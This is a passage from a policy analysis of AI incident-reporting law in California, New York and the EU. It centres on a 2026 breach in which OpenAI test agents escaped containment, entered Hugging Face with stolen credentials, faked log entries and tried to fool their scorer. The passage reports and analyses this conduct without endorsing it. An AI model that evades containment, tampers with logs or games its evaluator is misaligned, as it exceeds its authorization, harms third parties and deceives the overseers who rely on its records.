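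The deception clause is harder to apply. KQED reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the text excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not to see whether the models would mislead OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could argue that a hacking test invites a model to defeat any controls it meets. That reading seems strained, because the controls belonged to OpenAI's own network and were not part of the task.

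So the exclusion probably doesn't settle the matter, and two questions remain. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. Logs are a form of monitoring, so the faked log entries that METR found fit the clause fairly well, though they were only small tests. The agents also aimed to fool the test's scorer, but it is more doubtful that a scorer counts as a control.

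The other question is whether this happened in a manner that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute gives no baseline for the increase, and competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether the test is met. One could argue that hundreds of agents evading containment, organising an attack and tampering with their own logs shows that a far more destructive attack is more likely than people had thought. Another could equally argue that small tests of log-faking, in pursuit of a better score, are weak evidence about events that kill 50 people.

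Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings about the logs, when there was much less public evidence about deception. If the faked entries met the definition and OpenAI first learned of them from METR's report on 26 August, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been 10 September. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't address the deception clause, which applies whether or not an event is a cybersecurity incident.

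### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local in September that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach because it had "multiple state pathways". His view of SB 53, the law that replaced it, seems to have shifted during the year. In February he said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, just after OpenAI admitted its role, he told KQED that the law was strong. He was running for Congress throughout, partly on his AI record, which gives him a reason to present the veto as a mistake.

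The text of SB 1047 mostly supports him. It listed four ways an "artificial intelligence safety incident" could arise, and the breach fits two of them well: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required an injury or deception, and the bill did not exclude evaluations from incident reporting. That omission looks deliberate, because the bill did exempt "reasonable evaluation" from some other duties, such as the risk assessment due before a model's first use.

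But every pathway required the incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. There is a fairly strong case that it did, since for several days agents without hacking filters were loose on the internet with other people's credentials. They need not have threatened critical infrastructure, because the bill also counted as a critical harm $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with the required intent or recklessness. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only pursuing a test score and that nothing they did came close to causing damage on that scale. The argument would have resembled the one over SB 53's deception clause, but OpenAI would have been in a weaker position because it had fewer other conditions to rely on. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible, but he states it with more confidence than the bill's wording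 allows.

The deadline might have made more difference than the definition. SB 1047 gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public disclosure, and the state would have gained little from it. If the period had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began, when it could have been valuable. But the staff who received that alert decided that the test didn't need to stop, so they would probably not have concluded that it demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster.

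It is also uncertain whether SB 1047's other tools would have helped. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. But the first annual audit could have come as late as December 2026. The shutdown requirement would have ensured that OpenAI could stop its agents, but in June and July the people who could stop them didn't understand what was happening. A former OpenAI employee claimed more modestly that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by roughly two years. That is easier to believe, since regulators and auditors would at least have had some practice.

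### Narrow and broad definitions

Supporters of SB 53 see its narrowness as a strength. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary published soon after the signing by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. In practice, a narrow definition also spares the Office many minor reports and makes clear what a company facing a penalty must report, because deaths and injuries are easy to recognise.

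Reason Foundation also proposed judging the law by whether the information it produces helps the state respond to risks. It worried that companies would send in too much, with quarterly summaries that repeat themselves when nothing has changed and bury anything important. For incidents, the first year suggests that the state gets too little information. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face, California's law would not have helped bring the attack to light.

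In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature declared that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Clauses that make an incident reportable only after someone has died are poorly suited to that purpose. They make more sense in a law meant to assign blame for harm, but SB 53 creates no liability for the harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. In other words, legislators had set the thresholds for a future level of danger, too high to be met in 2026.

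Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The narrow definition contributes to this uncertainty, because when almost nothing is reportable, a developer can file no reports and still be in full compliance. The statute also gives the Office no express power to check by inspecting a company or demanding its logs. Under a wider definition, a company that filed no reports would look more suspicious, especially if its competitors were all filing them.

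A broad definition also has drawbacks. SB 1047 defined an incident by whether it increased the risk of a disaster, so a developer would have had three days to estimate how much an unusual event had raised that risk. Under such a test, a cautious company might report dozens of events and a less cautious one none, and the difference would reflect their legal advice more than their models. The deception clause in SB 53 has the same weakness.

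A definition can avoid both problems by naming observable conduct, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. Nobody then has to wait for an injury or estimate the odds of a catastrophe. But legislators must think of the conduct in advance. A rule about break-ins would have covered the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions, but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the 20 visa applications, since those models used channels that were open to anyone. Legislators would need several such rules and would have to keep adding to them.

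### The investigation and the calls for change

Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue under SB 53, is investigating the breach. He could sue without showing that it was a critical safety incident, because a large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. OpenAI had already faced such an accusation. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework.

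Bonta also has powers outside SB 53. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with his office, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He is also watching whether the industry complies with state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. If the investigation leads to penalties, they may well be based on one of these older laws or on the agreement.

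OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. It wants stronger internal controls, and it wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

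The proposal describes observable conduct, and the word "could" would cover failed attempts. As worded, however, it requires developers to monitor for that conduct, not to report it. This would help with the delays caused by OpenAI not knowing what its agents were doing, but it wouldn't change the definition that let the company stay silent once it knew. SB 53 already applies to unreleased models above the compute threshold, so extending it to training and testing would not by itself have made the breach reportable. California would also need to add the conduct to the law's list of critical safety incidents.

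People disagree about OpenAI's motives. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. The Next Web presents the request as a reversal, which is true for SB 1047 but less clear for SB 53. In 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom recommending that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's Code of Practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that the letter did not name SB 53, and describes the new position as a change of emphasis.

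The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, when there may not have been time to act on it. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that the legislature had not fixed the definition by then. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the statute requires a yearly review only of the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, not of a critical safety incident.

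## New York's RAISE Act: deadlines, supervision and penalties

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and creates an office to receive the reports. Large developers must also register with that office and pay its costs. But the amended Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, defines a critical safety incident using the same four clauses as SB 53. An event like the Hugging Face breach would therefore raise the same doubts in New York as that breach did in California.

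The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the final law. It required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text close to California's. The two states require identical safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments kept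 the 72-hour deadline, which Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* describes as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

### What starts the 72 hours

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger matters more, because a company can delay a determination but can't control when its engineers learn the facts. Fisher Phillips' summary mentions only the determination, so a company that relied on it might miss the deadline while waiting for its lawyers to finish. National Law Review advises developers to consider whether they already have a reasonable belief while still investigating, and to record when staff learned the relevant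 facts.

If the deadline depended only on the company's own determination, it would not have started running after OpenAI's alert of 27 June, because the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Under New York's wording, the deadline depends on what the facts would have led a reasonable developer to believe. Even so, what the staff knew that day probably didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The Act also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so a company could still argue that a discovery known to only one team, like the message board in May, did not trigger the deadline.

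A developer can know a fair amount about an incident after three days, but some of it may be wrong. A 72-hour report on the Hugging Face breach, due on 23 July, could have named the victim and roughly described the attack. It would probably have given the wrong motive, and it might have left out the accounts on four other services, which OpenAI disclosed five days later.

Such a report could still have satisfied New York's law, which requires the same few facts as California's. The hard part is explaining why an incident qualifies when that depends on deception. If OpenAI first learned of the faked log entries from METR's report, and those entries gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline would have been 29 August, 12 days before California's.

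Critics of short deadlines object that engineers who are busy containing an incident will write a poor report, and defenders reply that later updates can correct it. That reply only partly holds in New York, because the Act allows developers to amend their reports but does not require it, whereas the EU's Code requires regular updates. A company could therefore send a vague report on the third day and never add to it. The supervising office could fix this by regulation, since the Act lets it consider requiring further information after an incident. Honest mistakes carry little legal risk, because the Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If updates were compulsory, New York's short deadline would be clearly better than California's longer one, because an early warning is useful even when it is incomplete.

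New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, including the flaw that it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

New York may also accept reports made under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the office designates, provided its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in must send the office copies of its federal reports, and it violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. If the voluntary federal guidance of October qualified, a company could bind itself by opting in to report loss-of-control incidents that hurt nobody. It would have little reason to do so while New York's own definition is narrower.

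### Registration and quarterly filings

New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it can apply to developers headquartered elsewhere.

Each company must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, owners and three contacts for official inquiries, and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which ones accept that the law covers them.

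The registration rule is worded like a licensing requirement, barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the specific penalty for failing to file, imposed after notice and a hearing, is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register.

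As in California, large developers must also file summaries of any risk assessments they make of internal use. The default is to file every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to any change. Current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review.

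On that timetable, the filings would have come too late to warn anyone about the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had assessed the message board as a catastrophic risk when one of its teams noticed it in late May, the summary would have been due on 30 July, 17 days after the attack ended. The quarterly filings are better suited to showing slow changes, such as a company gradually giving its agents more access to its own systems.

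### Who will supervise the developers

The new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that existing department staff were already working on the law and that more full-time employees were due to join over the following months.

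The state budget includes $10.4 million for implementing the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a secondary report from Ukraine. The report adds that officials had not said how many people the office would eventually employ. The money covers staff and computer systems. Large developers will share DIGIT's running costs. If eight companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

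DIGIT has reliable funding and can write its own rules, but the Act doesn't expressly let it inspect a company or demand its logs. DIGIT will depend mainly on what developers submit, and it will need staff who can recognise an implausible risk assessment.

Some of that expertise may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched at Binghamton University in November. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Its research will include whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The researchers will use computing power from Empire AI, a state initiative, as News 12's *New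 York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reported.

But the Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models. The centre's researchers can test a released model as any customer could, but they would need the company's consent to test an unreleased one. They could have tested the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI had agreed.

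Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for the larger penalties. On 17 November she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and it was still seeking lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also advise other investigators in James's office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), which could help with cases that begin as complaints about fraud or data security. Priorities in other states may soon change, because 13 new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, according to Legal 500.

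### When concealment pays

A company that cares only about money will hide an incident if the gain from hiding it is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical developer from the opening section, has annual revenue of $20 billion. It discovers a reportable incident and expects that an investigation would delay its next model by two weeks, at a cost of $20 million in profit. It puts the chance of detection at 25%. For a first violation in New York, the expected penalty is 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000, far less than the $20 million it would save by not reporting. Even if detection were certain, the $1 million penalty would still be much smaller than that saving.

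The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for Kestrel. At the same chance of detection, the expected fine is $150 million, so concealment would lose money on average. The table compares the maximum penalties, and its last column gives the chance of detection at which the expected penalty equals Kestrel's $20 million gain.

| Maximum penalty | Amount for Kestrel | Time to earn it in revenue | Break-even chance of detection |
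|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | Impossible |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | Impossible |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | Impossible |
| New York's original bill, later violation | $30 million | 13 hours | 67% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days | 3.3% |

These are maximums, and a court or the European Commission could impose much less. But hiding one incident could lead to several penalties, because Kestrel might fail to report it, break its own safety framework and make a misleading public statement. If a New York court treated these as three successive violations, the maximum would be $7 million, made up of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. California could add $3 million for the same conduct. Illinois, whose similar law takes effect on the same day as New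 York's, might also bring a case. The combined $10 million from New York and California is half of Kestrel's gain.

Fixed penalties are most burdensome for the smallest companies they cover. Relative to revenue, a $1 million penalty is 40 times larger for a developer with revenue just over $500 million than for Kestrel. Developers below that threshold must also report incidents, but the Act's penalty clause, like California's, names only large developers, so the main deterrents for smaller ones would have to come from outside the Act.

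### Reputation, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Besides the fine, a company caught hiding an incident may lose customers and investor confidence, and injured parties may sue. If L is the total of these extra losses, concealment is profitable only when G > p × (F + L). With a 25% chance of detection, Kestrel breaks even at L = $79 million, about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Losing a few large corporate customers could easily cost that much. For a company that depends on being trusted, this loss is likely to deter concealment much more than the fine.

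However, L includes only the damage caused by the concealment itself. If customers would leave on learning of the incident even if the developer disclosed it, the prospect of losing them is a reason to conceal it. New York reduces this problem by exempting incident reports from its public records law, so a developer can report an incident to DIGIT without telling its customers. But DIGIT must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, so a company that fears an investigation may still choose not to report.

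The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their other legal claims intact. Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reported that a top New York enforcement lawyer suggested the makers of AI agents might face product liability claims over mishandled money despite their terms of service. The threat of a larger judgment can discourage developers from concealing incidents, but it may also be harder for them to report candidly because a report might help a plaintiff prove the case.

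James can also use other laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists New York's data security statute and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. The federal law could be hard to apply to agents that act without instructions, because its main offences require someone to gain access knowingly or intentionally, and the developer would argue that it did not intend the access.

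Whistleblowers make detection more likely. On 17 September James asked AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*), and her office has a confidential portal for these reports. Suppose 20 Kestrel employees know about the hidden incident and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. The extra loss needed to deter Kestrel then falls from $79 million to about $43 million.

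Real employees don't decide independently whether to report a problem, and a company can limit how many of them know about it. Fear of retaliation can also deter them. SB 53 has a chapter on whistleblower protection, but the RAISE Act has none, so New York employees would have to rely on other laws. Victims can also detect incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the message board in May. Problems that stay inside a company are therefore the safest to conceal, and they are also the ones that could give an authority the earliest warning.

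In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. Easier filing could help small developers and members of the public, but it would hardly affect Kestrel, which is worried about a two-week delay rather than the work of completing a form.

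New York may soon revise the law. A proposal called RAISE Act 2.0 would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and require audits by state-licensed organisations, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It might also limit the computing power that AI companies use. Hochul said in November that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026). Audits would make detection more likely, so the threat of reputational damage and lawsuits would deter companies more. Legislators would have to raise the fine to more than $80 million for it to deter Kestrel on its own at a 25% chance of detection.

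## The European Union's AI Act: serious incidents and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand documents from a developer, test its model, take the model off the European market and fine the company. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of this work. By contrast, neither California nor New York expressly lets officials inspect a frontier developer or demand its logs. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported that developers' duties under the Act began in 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

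### What a provider must report

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, according to the copy of the Act hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission has explained in guidance that the rules for general-purpose models also apply to agents.

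Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm that results, whether a model causes it directly or indirectly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists four kinds: death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment.

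The Act's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's. A death counts whether or not the developer lost control of its model, property damage has no minimum figure, and a breach of fundamental rights can qualify even if nobody is hurt or loses money. But the definition requires some harm, so the Act doesn't oblige a provider to report a near miss.

The Hugging Face breach might meet this definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure is known to have failed, and the Act doesn't define how much property damage counts as serious. The fundamental rights clause may fit better. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents took and used other people's login credentials. If some of those people were in the EU and this broke data protection law, the breach would be a serious incident regardless of the property damage. A lawyer could make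 this legal argument, but an engineer on call in July probably would not have thought of it.

### The Code of Practice: deadlines, near misses and outside testers

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, which the AI Act requires "without undue delay". Companies that don't sign the Code have only the Act's wording to go by. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), and OpenAI signed it in 2025.

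Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model led to.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

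The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must also report if it thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death. An attack can spread to other victims while the company investigates, so an early warning can do more good.

The Hugging Face breach fits the five-day row almost exactly. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July. The company could object that the Code can't widen the Act's definition, and that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms in Article 3(49). That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which signed the Code, because it would make the five-day deadline largely meaningless.

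After its first report of a serious incident, a developer must send regular updates and a final report. If Kestrel, the hypothetical developer, learned on 1 March that one of its agents had carried out a serious cyberattack, it would have to report by 6 March and send updates at least every four weeks, the first by 3 April and the second by 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 10 May, its final report would be due by 9 July.

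The Code also states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this sentence removes an incentive to claim that a doubtful event falls below the threshold. It is much weaker than a safe harbour, though, because it doesn't promise a smaller fine or stop the Commission from using the facts in a report to open a case.

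The Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis finds them in three of the Code's measures. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory draws on information about serious incidents and near misses to identify the risks of its models. Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess its whole safety framework if such events suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory may also have to update its Model Report because of such events. This is the document in which it explains a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

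A near miss can therefore reach the AI Office through a revised Model Report, without any incident report. This probably would not have worked for the message board at OpenAI, because the people who revise risk documents may not have known about the board. The internal model behind most of the attack may also have had no Model Report, because signatories write these reports for models they put on the market and this model was never meant for release.

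The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

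Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. This seems to overstate the law. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) mentions independent testers only as one option. A company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that good internal tests were enough.

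Outside testing also creates risks. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that Anthropic's three intrusions happened because its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a test and given the model real internet access. In October, Virkkunen said that independent evaluators as well as developers had lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. An evaluator that runs a dangerous model therefore needs containment as good as the developer's.

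### From an alert to a fine

The table lists the Commission's powers roughly in order of severity. Some depend on an earlier step, but the Commission does not have to use them all in sequence.

| Power | What must come first | What protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | The panel must give reasons, and the Commission can decide not to act |
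| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a systemic risk at EU level to investigate | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives |
| Request to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level | The company can offer binding commitments instead |
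| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A right to reasons and a hearing |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | A hearing on the Commission's preliminary findings, and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can issue alerts. It can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, if it gives good reasons and the request is necessary and proportionate. The panel met Virkkunen in October and warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. This seems to have been a briefing rather than a formal alert.

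Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission needs very little justification to ask a provider for its compliance documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. It could ask OpenAI who knew about the message board in May and why staff let the tests continue on 27 June. OpenAI kept both questions outside METR's investigation. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

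The Commission still has to rely on what the company chooses to hand over. METR could test whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete only because it could draw its own sample of messages. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people in the case of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, but mentions no equivalent power over the models themselves. OpenAI's research agents might count as systems because they are models with tools attached, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applied to them.

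Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance when written answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, and lets it appoint independent experts to do the work, according to ai-act-law.eu, an unofficial copy of the law. The Commission can also request source code and access through a programming interface or other technical means, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary. The Commission has since issued a regulation on how such evaluations work, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The draft covered the selection of experts and companies' procedural safeguards in cases that may end in a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

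Before August 2026, the Commission could only request access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without securing access. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, said the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of negotiation. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access for an evaluation.

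The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. It doesn't mention Article 55, which covers incident reporting and systemic risk management. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power to make a company report incidents or manage systemic risks. It would have to fine the company, restrict the model, or evaluate the model and find a serious risk. It is unclear whether legislators intended this omission.

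The Act is vaguest about when the Commission can use its strongest measures. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request that a provider reduce a risk, but it could in theory have a model recalled without ever testing it. In practice, a court would probably expect good evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules. Those rules entitle a company to written reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond, although an authority can act sooner in an emergency.

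These measures control what a company sells but not what it runs on its own computers. The Commission could not have withdrawn the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model was never on the market. It could have restricted the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Europe, but OpenAI could still have tested it in California. To change what a company does internally, the Commission would have to persuade it to offer binding commitments, order it to reduce a risk after an evaluation, or threaten a fine.

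The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

### The first four months

On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained these powers, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed it on their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, so it must have briefed the Commission within about a day of the discovery.

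The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

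On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that the Act required one. The wiki was dormant, nobody died, and no published account mentions damage to infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or under which provision OpenAI filed it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. The activity dated back to the spring, and Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

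OpenAI may have filed out of caution, since refusing to report would have looked bad so soon after the Hugging Face incident. Other companies might now find it harder to claim that a similar event is too small to report. But one filing doesn't settle what the law requires, and a company under less scrutiny could still read the definition of a serious incident narrowly. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that the Commission was examining OpenAI's.

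Accounts differ on when the autumn requests were sent. On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's hacks. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the AI Office had first found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Bloomberg later reported that the Commission had contacted both companies in October about the incidents.

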